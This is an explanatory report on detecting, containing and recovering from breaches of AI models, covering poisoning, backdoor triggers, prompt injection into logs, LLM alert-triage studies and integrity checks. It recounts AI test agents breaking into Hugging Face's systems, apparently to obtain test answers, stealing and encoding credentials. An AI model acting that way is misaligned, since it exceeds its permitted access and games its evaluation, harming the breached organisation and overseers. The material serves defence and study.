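# Breaches of AI models: detecting them, containing them, finding the cause and restoring a model that can be trusted

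## What a breach of an AI model is and what a response has to achieve

A breach of an AI model is an incident in which someone without authority steals or replaces a model, or alters the model, its training data or the material it works from. Organisations respond with the routines that security teams developed for ordinary computer intrusions, which are to detect the intruder, shut them out, find out what they touched and restore the systems. These routines work well enough for the servers and accounts around a model but badly for the model itself, because a trained model is a very large table of numbers, and a table that an intruder has changed looks much like an untouched one.

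A model's weights are the learned numbers, often billions of them, that determine how it turns input into output. During training, a program runs example after example through the model and adjusts the weights slightly each time, so that the output moves closer to what the example calls for. Engineers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training. Few companies train a large model from scratch. Most fine-tune an existing one, which means training it further on a smaller set of their own data.

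### What an intruder can reach

The weights are only one part of a deployed system. Other parts include the training data, the training code and the system prompt, which contains the standing instructions that an operator gives the model before any user's message. Many systems also have a retrieval store, which is a collection of documents that software searches before the model answers, and tools, which are other programs the model can run, such as a payments service or a customer database. All of this runs on servers, with the usual accounts and keys.

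Theft is the simplest case. A model with 8 billion weights, at two bytes each, fills about 16 gigabytes, so a thief can copy the product of long training onto a memory stick. A thief can also work without entering the servers, by sending the model many questions and training an imitation on the answers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), reports in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that this method cannot produce an exact copy. The thief gets a different model that performs about as well. A thief may also be after private conversations in the training data or confidential papers in the retrieval store, which can be worth more than the weights.

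An intruder who replaces a model puts another weights file where the servers expect the approved one. There are more ways to alter a model, and some changes are much easier for the owner to see than others. Anyone can read a system prompt and compare it with last week's, or read a document planted in the retrieval store. A change to the training data has no effect until the next training run. It then passes into the weights, where nobody can read it and where it stays even if someone later deletes the offending examples. Tampering with the training code, which for NIST includes the outside software libraries the code relies on, also takes effect only at the next training run.

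An attacker can also steer a model through its inputs without changing its weights. The usual method is prompt injection, in which the attacker inserts instructions into text that the model processes. This works because, as NIST explains, a language model receives data and instructions through the same channel. Blocking the hostile text stops the behaviour, so steering is easier to fix than altered weights, though not always easier to notice.

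### Poisoning, backdoors and triggers

Data poisoning means adding or changing training examples so that the model learns something the attacker wants. *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project under the standards body OASIS, gives an example in which someone slips fake reviews into a dataset and the model comes to favour certain products. Any customer who asks about those products may get a biased answer, so a careful tester has a fair chance of noticing the bias.

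A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger the attacker chose, which makes it harder to catch. In NIST's example from image recognition, a model labels pictures correctly unless they contain a small square of white pixels, in which case it gives the label the attacker picked. With text, the trigger might be a secret phrase that makes a content filter pass harmful material as safe.

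Poisoning is a method of attack that can produce a backdoor, but either can occur without the other. An intruder who can write to the weights file can insert a backdoor without changing any training data, and poisoned data can shift a model's behaviour broadly without a trigger.

NIST adds that the trigger has to be rare in normal use, because a common one would degrade the model's everyday performance and make users suspicious. Ordinary testing measures everyday performance, so a well-made backdoor leaves the usual test scores unchanged, and a good score is weak evidence that a model is sound.

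### Two meanings of "black box"

People mean two different things when they call an AI model a black box. One is that the model is opaque. Even with access to every weight, nobody, including the engineers who trained the model, can read the numbers as an explanation of what it does. Microsoft warns incident responders on its security blog to look for the root cause of a harmful output in probabilities shaped by training data, context and user inputs, rather than in a line of code.

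The other meaning concerns who has access to what. A company that rents a model through a vendor's interface can study only its own inputs and outputs, while the vendor keeps the weights and training records. Security researchers grade this access from white-box, which is access to everything, to black-box, which is access to inputs and outputs only.

A contract clause or a cooperative vendor can give investigators the access they lack in an afternoon, but the model will still be opaque. An investigator who obtains the weights can run tests that were impossible without them, yet still cannot find the fault by reading the file.

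### The ordinary response cycle

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the third revision of NIST's guide SP 800-61, sets out an incident response cycle that most security teams would recognise. Its definition of an incident, taken from US law, covers anything that, without lawful authority, harms or is about to harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or an information system, as well as anything that violates law or security policy. Theft of a model is therefore a loss of confidentiality, while replacing or altering one is a loss of integrity.

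The previous revision, from 2012, drew the work as a circle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and a review afterwards. Nelson and colleagues explain that incidents were then fairly rare and narrow, and that teams usually finished with one in a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, so they replaced the circle with six functions from NIST's general cybersecurity framework. Govern, Identify and Protect run all the time as preparation. Detect, Respond and Recover make up the incident response, and teams feed lessons back at every point instead of waiting for the end.

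CoSAI keeps this cycle and fills in what each step means for an AI system.

| Step | NIST function | What CoSAI adds for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Govern, Identify, Protect | Keep an inventory of datasets, models and prompts; settle who may put new weights into service; encrypt checkpoints |
| Detect | Detect | Log prompts, outputs, model version, retrieved documents and tool calls |
| Contain | Respond | Switch to a safe snapshot, slow down access, revoke leaked keys |
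| Remove the cause | Respond | Delete poisoned data, rebuild the retrieval index, return to a secure version |
| Recover | Recover | Retrain from a trusted baseline; test before going live |
| Learn | Identify (Improvement) | Update threat models, monitoring and response plans |

Most of this is sound, but the words "safe", "secure" and "trusted" in the right-hand column are hard to apply to an AI model. A team can usually establish which copy of a web server fits such a description, but doing so for a set of weights may be the hardest part of the response.

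### Where the cycle assumes too much

When it announced the framework, CoSAI (2025) described the usual response to a data breach as isolating the affected machines, reviewing the logs, patching the vulnerability and restoring from backup. These steps rely on assumptions about software that do not hold for models.

**The same input can give different outputs.** An engineer who investigates a software fault repeats the step that failed and watches it fail again. This may not work with a language model, which usually draws each next word at random from a set of probabilities, so the same question can bring different answers. *When the Playbook Breaks* (Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that a malicious prompt may succeed in one session and fail in the next, and advises investigators to reconstruct events from logs instead of trying to rerun them. CoSAI recommends keeping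 the raw outputs for the same reason. Someone who holds the weights can switch off the random drawing and get nearly repeatable answers, but those answers show how the model behaves under the new settings, not the ones in use when a customer got a strange reply.

Whether a defect can be located and patched depends on where the change was made. Microsoft observes that bad behaviour can arise from training data, fine-tuning choices, user context and retrieved documents acting together, so an investigation may narrow down the contributing factors without ever isolating one defect. That holds once a change has reached the weights, where the closest thing to a patch is more training, which can alter a great many weights at once. It is a little too broad for breaches in general, because an edited system prompt can be located and fixed by restoring the old text. Meghnagi and colleagues recommend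 re-running a standing set of tests after any fix, because a change to an AI system can disturb seemingly unrelated behaviour.

**A backup may already be compromised.** Nelson and colleagues recommend checking every backup of an ordinary system for signs of compromise, corruption and other integrity problems before restoring from it. A model needs more than this check, because a checkpoint can match the file the engineers saved bit for bit and still contain a backdoor if the training data was poisoned. CoSAI advises validating checkpoints against performance and fairness thresholds, but that is not enough to rule out a backdoor of the kind NIST describes, which leaves everyday performance unchanged. The team needs a trusted copy, which is a version of the model or dataset whose origin and integrity it can show from records that the intruder could not change.

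Nelson and colleagues suggest that an organisation may have to replace compromised hardware after the worst intrusions, where a skilled attacker has hidden how much they did. The nearest equivalent for an AI model is to discard it and train it again, but the training data may be compromised too.

### An invented case: the insurer

In this invented example, an insurer runs an assistant that answers policyholders' questions and helps staff with claims. The assistant uses an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, or weights, which the publisher lets anyone download. Every 30 days, the insurer fine-tunes the model on 50,000 conversations that its staff have reviewed. It keeps the conversations in a training store and the finished versions of the model in a registry, from which its servers load the version in service.

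Today the security team discovers that a stolen credential has given someone write access to the store and the registry. The insurer keeps its logs for 30 days, and the oldest ones already show the intruder's activity.

| Version | Training date | What the logs establish |
|---|---|---|
| 7, in service | 20 days ago | The intruder had write access when training ran |
| 6 | 50 days ago | Nothing: the logs begin 20 days later |
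| 5 | 80 days ago | Nothing: the logs begin 50 days later |

The exposure window is the period in which an intruder could have changed the model or anything it was built from. Here it has lasted at least 30 days, and nobody knows when it began. Version 7 falls inside it. Version 5 looks the safest because it is the oldest, but the stolen credential could write to the registry throughout the past month, so the file labelled "version 5" may not be the one the insurer saved 80 days ago. The next fine-tuning run is due in 10 days and will use conversations from the same store.

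The insurer can download the publisher's original weights again. This is valuable because this intruder could not reach the publisher's copy, but it does not restore the fine-tuned assistant, and the insurer still has to trust the publisher. The insurer depends on both an open model and fine-tuning. In slides from 2025, Vassilev, who worked on NIST's taxonomy, warned that open models invite backdoor poisoning and that fine-tuning may also be vulnerable to poisoning.

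Whether this counts as an AI incident yet depends on whose definition the insurer uses. Meghnagi and colleagues reserve the term for compromises through AI-specific methods that traditional security systems cannot identify. That definition suits prompt injection, but stealing a credential is a traditional method, so the insurer could file the matter under account theft, change the password and leave version 7 running. The broader test in Nelson and colleagues serves the insurer better. Under that test, this is already an incident because someone without authority can write to the model, which puts its integrity in jeopardy. The response should therefore start before anyone has found a bad answer.

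The insurer then has to find out whether the intruder still has access. Revoking one credential may not be enough to keep them out, because someone with a month of access may have created other ways in. The insurer also has to find out whether anyone changed the model, and how, because how far back the damage could go depends on the method. Swapping a file in the registry spoils only one version, while poisoned conversations spoil every version trained on them. Finally, the insurer has to decide which version it can use. Policyholders will be asking about their claims tomorrow morning, so it may have to choose before it knows whether anyone altered the model.

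## Using AI to detect an intrusion into the systems around a model

The intruder had been inside for at least 30 days when the insurer discovered the stolen credential. Watching the assistant's answers would have been a poor way to catch them sooner, because a well-made backdoor leaves everyday behaviour unchanged. But to change a model, an intruder has to log in, find the files and write to them, and those steps leave the same records as any other intrusion. Detection therefore starts with the servers and accounts, and then moves to checking the weights for signs of theft or alteration.

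### How anomaly detection works

Anomaly detection means learning what normal activity looks like and flagging what departs from it. The security team first chooses which events to log. The useful ones around a model are logins, reads of the training data, writes to the model registry, and traffic leaving the network. This choice matters more than the algorithm, because a detector can't flag an event that wasn't logged. The security vendor Rapid7 recommends checking what dataset-processing jobs read, because a job that converts files has no reason to read stored passwords. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends monitoring accounts used by programs rather than people, which intruders favor because nobody notices when a program runs at night.

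Software then learns a baseline from past events. For example, a claims clerk might log in on weekdays between eight and six and open about 40 files. The software scores each new event by how far it departs from the baseline and raises an alert when the score passes a threshold that the team has set. A lower threshold catches more intruders but also flags more harmless events. Other software looks for related alerts, such as several on the same account, and pages a person if the combination looks serious enough.

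One common way to compute the score is the isolation forest, which Liu, Ting and Zhou introduced in 2008. It works because random splits separate an unusual event from the rest sooner than a typical one. The team describes each event by a few measures, such as the hour, the megabytes read and the files written. The program takes a random sample of, say, 256 past events, picks one measure at random, and splits the sample at a random value between that measure's lowest and highest. It splits each part again in the same way until every event stands alone (in practice it stops earlier and estimates how many more splits it would need). These splits form one tree, and the program builds about a hundred trees from different samples.

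To score a new event, the program runs it down every tree and counts the cuts. A login at 3 a.m. that reads nine gigabytes ends up alone after a few cuts, while a login at 10 a.m. that reads five megabytes sits in a crowd and needs many. The score is

s = 2^(−h/c), where c = 2 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(n−1)) − 2(n−1)/n

Here h is the event's average number of cuts over all the trees, n is the sample size, and c is the expected average number of cuts for a sample of that size. For 256 events, c is about 10.2. An event that needs 10.2 cuts scores 0.5, one that needs 12 scores 0.44, and one that needs 4 scores 0.76.

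The score measures how odd an event is, and many odd events are harmless. For example, the insurer's own fine-tuning run writes a 16-gigabyte file to the registry once every 30 days, and that write would be one of the highest-scoring events of the month.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose the insurer's systems record 1,000,000 events a day, 10 of them the intruder's, and a good detector catches 99% of malicious events and wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless ones. It would raise about 10 true alerts and 1,000 false ones a day, so about 1% of alerts would be real. At five minutes each, reading them all would take about 84 hours of work every day.

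Catching more of the intruder's events hardly helps, because a detector that caught all of them would still raise 1,000 false alerts alongside 10 true ones. Lowering the false positive rate would help much more, but for half of the alerts to be real, it would have to fall from 0.1% to about 0.001%, a hundredfold improvement in a detector that was already good.

An easier solution is to correlate alerts, so that the software pages someone only when several fall on one account within a day. Suppose the million events come from 10,000 accounts with 100 events each, and the intruder uses only one of them. A harmless account then produces a false alert about once every ten days, and the chance that it produces three or more in one day is roughly 1 in 6,600.

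| When the software pages someone | False pages a day | Pages about the intruder | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| At every alert | 1,000 | 10 | 1% |
| At three alerts on one account | 1.5 | 1 | 40% |
| At four alerts on one account | 0.04 | 1 | 96% |
| At three alerts, if false alerts come in bursts of ten | 100 | 1 | 1% |

The 40% and 96% figures are calculated as if one false alert on an account doesn't make another more likely. In practice, false alerts tend to cluster. A single harmless change, such as a new laptop or a rescheduled backup, can set off ten alerts on one account in an afternoon. If all 1,000 false alerts came in bursts like that, 100 harmless accounts would pass the threshold every day and the team would be back at 1%. Most organisations are somewhere between these two cases, and they can find out where by checking how their past false alerts clustered.

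The calculation also assumes that the detector has an independent 99% chance of catching each of the intruder's ten actions, but a detector that misses an unfamiliar technique once will probably miss it every time. An intruder who spreads ten actions over ten accounts will also never set off three alerts on any one account, which is a reason to group alerts by machine as well. Signals of different kinds are stronger evidence of an intrusion than repeats of one kind, because an odd login hour, a large download and a new destination for outbound traffic have few harmless causes in common.

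### Language models that read alerts

Someone still has to triage the alerts, deciding which to close and which to investigate. Older software follows a fixed procedure, whereas a language model can read an alert, decide what other information is needed, search the logs and read the results. *CORTEX*, a proposal for one such system, notes that vendors of similar products advertise end-to-end investigation and large speedups.

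A language model is too slow to read every event. *Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage* (2025) reports that existing approaches take three to five seconds per alert, which it calls too slow for real-time work. That speed would be fine for the insurer's 1,010 daily alerts, which would take 50 to 84 minutes in all. Reading the million raw events one after another at that speed would take more than a month. The language model therefore reads only the alerts from a faster detector, and never sees events that the detector doesn't flag.

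*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such triage works. The researchers replayed four days of recorded network activity through a live log-search system and gave GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, 1,247 alerts to investigate, 225 of which were caused by an attack. They tried five ways of organising the work. In the simplest, the model made up to three searches and then decided. In the others, it searched repeatedly, took a majority vote over three investigations, revised its own verdict, or wrote checking questions and answered them. The simplest method did best but still dismissed 40.4% of the attack alerts, while the worst dismissed 70.2%.

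The transcripts explain much of this. The version that runs repeated searches dismissed 98.6% of attacks when every search came back empty, compared with 30.3% when at least one search found something. The model treated an empty result as a sign that nothing was wrong, even though it may only have looked at the wrong hour or the wrong machine. In the version with checking questions, self-review corrected 25 wrong decisions but made 132 correct ones wrong.

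Tsegai and colleagues then built a system, AIDA, to address these faults. One instance of the model gathers evidence and reaches a verdict. A second receives the evidence but not the reasoning, and looks for flaws in the verdict. A third makes the final decision, and may close an alert only if there is positive evidence that it is harmless or the search was sufficiently complete. On the same alerts, AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attacks (3.1%) and wrongly escalated 12 of the 1,022 harmless alerts. It took 12.7 seconds and cost about 11 cents per alert.

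If those error rates held at the insurer, AIDA would cut 1,010 daily alerts to about 21, nearly half of them real, and reading time from 84 hours to under two. This calculation allows for attacks making up only 1% of the insurer's alerts, compared with 18% in the test. But the error rates might well not hold, mainly because the test attacks had so little variety. Automated probing of a web server caused 220 of the 225 attack alerts, and AIDA missed four of the other five. The sample also contained 433 successful mail logins, all harmless, so a system that closed every one would have made no mistakes on them.

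In one example from Tsegai and colleagues, AIDA correctly closes an alert about seven logins in three minutes, partly because there had been no failed attempts and the address was internal. The same reasoning would clear a thief using the insurer's stolen credential from a machine inside its network, since someone with a valid password can also log in without a failed attempt.

It is also unclear how much of AIDA's success comes from its elaborate structure. On a subset of 300 alerts, the evidence-gathering instance alone caught 50 of 54 attacks, as many as the full system. It used less than a fifth of the computation but raised five false alarms instead of one. The choice of model made a much larger difference. On the same subset, the full system also caught 50 attacks when it ran on Qwen3.5 9B, a small open-weight model, but only 5 when it ran on Llama 3.1 8B, which is about the same size.

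*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) reports higher figures from a newer model on a much smaller set. GPT-5 classified 97.1% of 35 alerts correctly, and GPT-4o-mini classified 51.4% correctly. Only five of the alerts were real attacks, and each model caught four of them, so the models differed only in how many false alarms they raised. A program that dismissed every alert would have scored 86%. Catching four of five attacks is consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from about 30% to over 99%.

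### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a public site where companies and researchers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability when its AI agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems, apparently looking for the answers to the test. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July in *Security incident disclosure* (2026), before it knew whose agents they were. On 27 July it published a technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026).

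The timeline's summary, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions (17,613 in Hugging Face's replay of the incident) between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July. For the first two days, the agents were working on other organisations' machines. Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf dates the intrusion into Hugging Face itself from Saturday 11 July to Monday 13 July in Republic World's *OpenAI Misses Week‑Long Breach as Rogue AI Agent Hacks Company Systems*, a Reuters report. Saturday was the busiest day, with 7,677 actions, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

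The agents got in through a malicious dataset. Hugging Face's servers process uploaded datasets automatically, and weaknesses in that process exposed files on a server and later let the agents run code there. They collected credentials and moved into several internal clusters, which are groups of servers that work together.

Hugging Face credits AI with the detection. A language model triaged the security records, and correlating several signals revealed the compromise. Combining signals in this way is the method from the base-rate calculation. Rob T. Lee, a co-author of the main post-mortem, explains on the website of SANS, a security training institute, that each probe on its own was too weak a signal to escalate.

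The response then failed at the last step, alerting the team on call. Hatagale's *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)* reports that the system combined the signals into a coherent picture but did not raise the alert's severity, so it never paged the team. In noze's reading of the same timeline, the system did not combine the signals. After cutting off the agents' access on the Monday, Hugging Face changed its alerting so that a high-severity signal now pages someone within minutes on any day of the week. That change and the company's own statement both support Hatagale's account of the failure.

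The logs held 17,600 actions, too many to read by hand in reasonable time, so the responders gave them to language models. They first tried commercial models that run on the vendors' servers. The vendors' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. The company says the work took hours instead of days, though nobody outside it has measured this. A plain search of the logs had found only a quarter of the secrets the agents had taken, because the agents had encoded the rest. GLM-5.2 worked out the encoding with a key the agents had left in their own logs.

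The responders had recovered those logs from an outside machine that the agents used as a base, and they matched them against Hugging Face's own records. They were lucky to have this evidence, because a more careful intruder would have left much less. SC Media's *Dead drops in public* provides a partial independent check. In it, a threat-intelligence team describes 544 objects that it catalogued from two public repositories the agents used for storage. The objects cover less than nine hours of the campaign.

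Much of what the agents left behind was misleading. Fortune (2026) reports that most of their actions failed, and Hatagale counts only 56 that carried data out. Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face*, which draws on the post-mortem that the Cloud Security Alliance published, describes agents repeating steps that had already worked and thousands of lines of incoherent text in the logs. The agents had also scattered code from their test across the servers, and it closely resembled rootkits, which are programs that hide an intruder's presence. The responders rebuilt any machine where they could not tell the two apart. In total, they rebuilt about a third of the infrastructure from clean images, which are saved copies of a server's software.

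Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models, datasets or hosted applications. The agents had read five datasets of test solutions (Red Sky Alliance reports three partial datasets). They had also gained write access to the company's source code, but noze reports that the review found no unauthorised changes and that the published software packages matched their expected digests, short fingerprints computed from a file's contents. The evidence for the packages is strong because investigators could compare them with those digests. When investigators have only logs, the reliability of a finding of "no evidence of tampering" depends on how complete the logs are.

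### Slow intruders, bad baselines and untested products

The agents at Hugging Face produced a lot of detectable activity, but an intruder who spreads ten actions over 30 days will rarely set off three alerts in one day. The team can count alerts over 30 days instead, but each harmless account then collects three false alerts on average, so the team has to raise the threshold from three to about ten. If the false alerts fall at random, about 11 harmless accounts will still reach it each month along with the intruder's, which is few enough to check.

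Keeping the logs for long enough may be harder. *CORTEX* (2025) cites an IBM figure of 241 days to identify and contain a breach, but the insurer keeps its logs for 30 days. Based on its schedule, the insurer trained version 1 of the assistant about 200 days ago, so a 241-day breach could cover every version it has made.

A baseline should also come from a period without an intruder, and the insurer's logs don't include one. A detector trained on them will treat the intruder's habits as normal. The team can instead compare an account with others that do the same work, or write down what the account is supposed to do and flag everything else. It can also plant decoys, which the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) recommends, according to Lee. No employee has a reason to use a fake password, so an alert on one needs no baseline and is very likely to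 be real. But an intruder who already has a working credential may never touch the decoy.

Even a clean baseline becomes outdated as staff join and leave and jobs move to different nights, which causes more false alerts. Relearning the baseline every week fixes this, but an intruder who does slightly more each week can then make their activity part of the normal pattern. Keeping an old baseline alongside the new one helps, because the team can review events that only one of them flags.

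An intruder can write instructions into the logs that a language model reads, for example by putting a command to close the alert in a file name. *Information-Dense Reasoning* lists this kind of prompt injection as a risk and calls for output checks and human review. A team can also have some events, such as unscheduled writes to the registry, always go to a person instead of letting the model decide. It is unknown how well AIDA would resist such an attack, because Tsegai and colleagues used recorded attacks, which cannot adapt to the defender.

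Vendors' claims about detecting intrusions need more rigorous testing than they usually get. After the Hugging Face intrusion, the security company Elastic wrote that its existing rules already watch for the behaviour involved. Perhaps they do, but a rule that in principle matches an attack can also raise alarms on many harmless jobs every day, so a buyer needs to know about false alarms as well as detection. Hatagale, whose own firm sells security testing, suggests replaying the intrusion against a product to see which action first triggers an alarm, and checking whether an ordinary processing job triggers one too.

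### The event the insurer missed

Suppose the stolen credential belongs to the insurer's fine-tuning job, a program that needs to log in only once every 30 days. The logs record 13 logins by its account in the past 30 days. One, 20 days ago, was for the run that produced version 7, and the other 12 were the intruder's.

An isolation forest trained on this account's logins would give its highest anomaly score to the genuine run, because its 16-gigabyte write sets it apart. The intruder's twelve logins would score lower because they resemble one another, so each takes several cuts to isolate. A language model might also miss the intrusion, since every login succeeded at the first attempt with a valid credential and a search for failed attempts would find nothing.

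A one-line rule would have worked: raise an alert whenever this account logs in and no fine-tuning run is due. It needs no baseline and would produce very few false alerts because the account is used for only one job. A single alert should page someone immediately, because the account can write to the registry. An intruder could evade the rule by logging in only during a scheduled run, so the insurer should also check which machine each login comes from.

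The earliest of the twelve logins was on the first day of the surviving logs, so the rule would have fired at least 30 days ago, ten days before the insurer trained version 7. The insurer could then have postponed that training run until it had checked the conversations. It can now compare the twelve logins with changes in the training store and the registry, but it has no record of any earlier logins.

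## Telling whether the model itself was stolen, replaced or altered

The insurer's security team knows from the twelve logins when the intruder could have changed or copied the assistant. To check for changes, a team that holds the model's files can compare them with a record it made earlier, while a company that rents its model can only compare today's answers with older ones. Copying a model doesn't change it, so evidence of theft has to come from outgoing traffic.

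### Comparing files with hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash is a short number that a program computes from the entire contents of a file. SHA-256, the usual choice, produces 256 bits for a file of any size. Changing one bit of the file changes about half the bits of the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. A team that recorded the hash of a model's weights can compute it again later and compare the two to learn whether any weight has changed.

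A hash would expose a small change to a model as surely as it would expose the replacement of the whole file. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* describes an experiment in which Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a lasting backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters. In a model the size of the insurer's, that would be about 1.6 million weights.

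An unsigned hash is only as safe as the place where the team keeps it, because an intruder who can overwrite the weights can often overwrite the recorded hash too. A digital signature makes the change much harder to hide. The signer computes it from the hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. An intruder without the private key can't produce a valid signature for an altered file.

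A model also comes with configuration files and a tokenizer, which splits text into words or pieces of words. Changing either can change the model's behaviour even if the weights stay the same. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) therefore has a signing format that uses one signature to cover a list of every file and its hash. According to PyPI's *A tool for signing and verifying ML models*, the software verifies the signature and then recomputes the hashes. The user also has to state whose signature they expect, as the commands in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* show. Otherwise, an intruder could sign an altered model with their own key and pass the check.

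Teams should verify a model before they load it, since some model files can run code on loading. Some hash mismatches will be harmless. Many operators quantise a model, storing each weight with fewer bits to save memory, and this changes the file's hash. The team then needs a new signature for the quantised file and a record of which original it came from.

### What a matching hash leaves open

A matching hash shows only that the file hasn't changed since someone recorded the hash, so a version that the insurer trained on poisoned conversations and then signed will pass every later hash check.

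The Coalition for Secure AI (2026), in its guidance on signing, separates integrity claims from provenance claims. In an integrity claim, a signer attests that a model has a certain hash. A provenance claim is that a certain process produced the model. For a fine-tuned model, a useful provenance record would include the hashes of the base model, dataset and training code, and the settings of the training run. An investigator could then check whether the run used the conversations staff had approved.

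Provenance records identify what went into a model but don't show that it was harmless, so a poisoned dataset can have an accurate record. An intruder who controls the system that writes the records can also write false ones. A separate system should therefore hold the signing key and compute the hashes itself instead of accepting whatever the training job reports.

Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies to "establish provenance before behavior" in their October 2026 guidance on open-weight models, Help Net Security reports. A company should first use a signature to confirm that the file it received is the one the developer published, and then test the model's behaviour, because testing can't establish which model the file contains. If the developer didn't sign the model, the company should record its integrity as an open risk.

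It makes sense to check a model's hash before testing its behaviour, because computing a hash is quick and gives a definite answer, while a behavioural test may never include the trigger. ProjectDiscovery, a security company, showed how little an attacker needs by hiding a backdoor in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a public dataset and a rented processor. The altered model revealed a project's credentials when the trigger appeared. Checking for Alibaba's signature would expose such a copy if someone passed it off as the original. But it wouldn't protect a customer who knowingly downloaded a stranger's fine-tuned version, because the stranger could honestly sign that version as their own.

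### Comparing answers through an interface

A customer who rents a model can't hash its file because they don't have it. The model's answers vary even when it hasn't been changed, so the customer has to compare many of them at once.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, devised a statistical test for this. They took 25 prompts and collected an average of 10 answers to each from a reference copy of the model and 10 from the interface. For every pair of answers to the same prompt, a program counts the positions at which the two answers have the same token. It then computes

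D = (average matches between two reference answers) + (average matches between two interface answers) − 2 × (average matches between one of each)

If both sets come from the same model, the three averages are about equal and D is close to zero. Suppose instead that, on average, two reference answers match at 20 positions out of 50, two interface answers match at 22, and a reference answer and an interface answer match at 15. Then D is 20 + 22 − 2 × 15 = 12. To find out how large D can get by chance, the program draws both sets from the reference model a thousand times. It sets the alarm threshold at the value that D exceeds in only 5% of those draws.

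With 250 answers from each side, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% against models that the researchers had quantised or had watermarked with a statistical pattern that marks text as machine-made. In the summer of 2024, they tested 31 commercial endpoints, each one model at one provider. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of the weights Meta had published. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints passed every test.

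Some interfaces also return the probabilities the model assigned to its most likely next tokens, which reveal much more than the text does. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends the model the single letter "x" and gets one token back. The test collects ten sets of the logarithms of these probabilities and compares them with ten earlier sets. It averages each token's value within each group, then averages the differences between the groups. To find how large a difference chance alone would produce, it shuffles the twenty sets at random between the two groups.

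The researchers tried this on 290 modified versions of five open models. A modified model scored higher than an unmodified one 91.5% of the time, compared with 67% for the test by Gao and colleagues and 50% for guessing. Hourly sampling would cost 14 cents a year instead of $146. The method could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning, but it was worse at detecting LoRA, a popular way of fine-tuning that makes much smaller changes to the model.

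This sensitivity might help detect backdoors. Fine-tuning usually shifts the whole model slightly, so training in a backdoor could change the probabilities after "x" even if the model's test scores stay the same. The alarm would then go off even if nobody knew the backdoor's trigger. But the researchers tested ordinary fine-tuning, random noise and deleted weights, not backdoors, and an intruder who knows about the monitoring could try to keep those probabilities steady.

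*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 23% of the endpoints reached on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return token probabilities. Its method detects changes without them, using prompts on which two next tokens are almost tied. A model gives each token a score z and picks it with a probability proportional to e^(z/T), where T is the temperature, a setting that controls randomness. At a temperature of 0.001, two tokens tied for the highest score each appear half the time. If a change to the model raises one of those scores by 0.01, that token becomes e^10, or about 22,000, times as likely as the other, which practically disappears from the answers. The same change would have no visible effect on a prompt where one token already scores 1 higher than the rest.

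To find suitable prompts, the program sends random prompts three times each and keeps those that produce more than one answer. This took fewer than 1,500 requests on most commercial endpoints. The method costs about a thirtieth as much as the next cheapest text-only method.

### Ordinary changes that look like tampering

These tests show only that something has changed, and providers change their systems often. In a 2025 study, Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. They report that two providers didn't reply when asked about the changes and two others wouldn't give details. Nobody outside those companies knows which of the 37 were model updates, hardware or software changes, or false alarms.

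In 2025, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded Claude's answers for weeks and at their peak affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, according to the 2026 paper by Chauvin and colleagues. That same year, the version of Grok on X ran with a modified system prompt on three occasions. xAI blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update. In either case, a customer comparing answers could have noticed a change, but couldn't have told from the answers alone whether anyone had acted without authority.

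Quantisation can also change a model's outputs without a breach, and tests don't detect it consistently. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) finds that detection depends on both the prompts and the model. A daily test at the 5% significance level would raise about 18 false alarms a year even if the model never changed.

Partial substitution is harder to detect, because a provider that sends one request in ten to a cheaper model still gives genuine answers to the other nine. *API-TAIL* (2026), a preprint from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to distinguish this from honest differences in settings. The tester needs a copy of the claimed model and uses it to score each answer:

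z = Σ(s − H) / √(Σσ²)

Here s measures how improbable each token is under the copy, H is the expected value of s under the copy at that point, and σ² is the variance of s. The sums run over all the tokens in the answer. Legitimate changes, such as a different temperature or a default system prompt, tend to shift all the scores together. The program finds the temperature that brings the scores back to around zero, then counts the answers that still score above 3. It raises an alarm if there are more of these than expected under any of 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

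With 200 requests, the test had a false alarm rate of at most 6.9% on each of 26 honest endpoints. It detected a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. In one of the other three, where an older Qwen model replaced a newer one, it never detected a 10% substitution, even with 400 requests.

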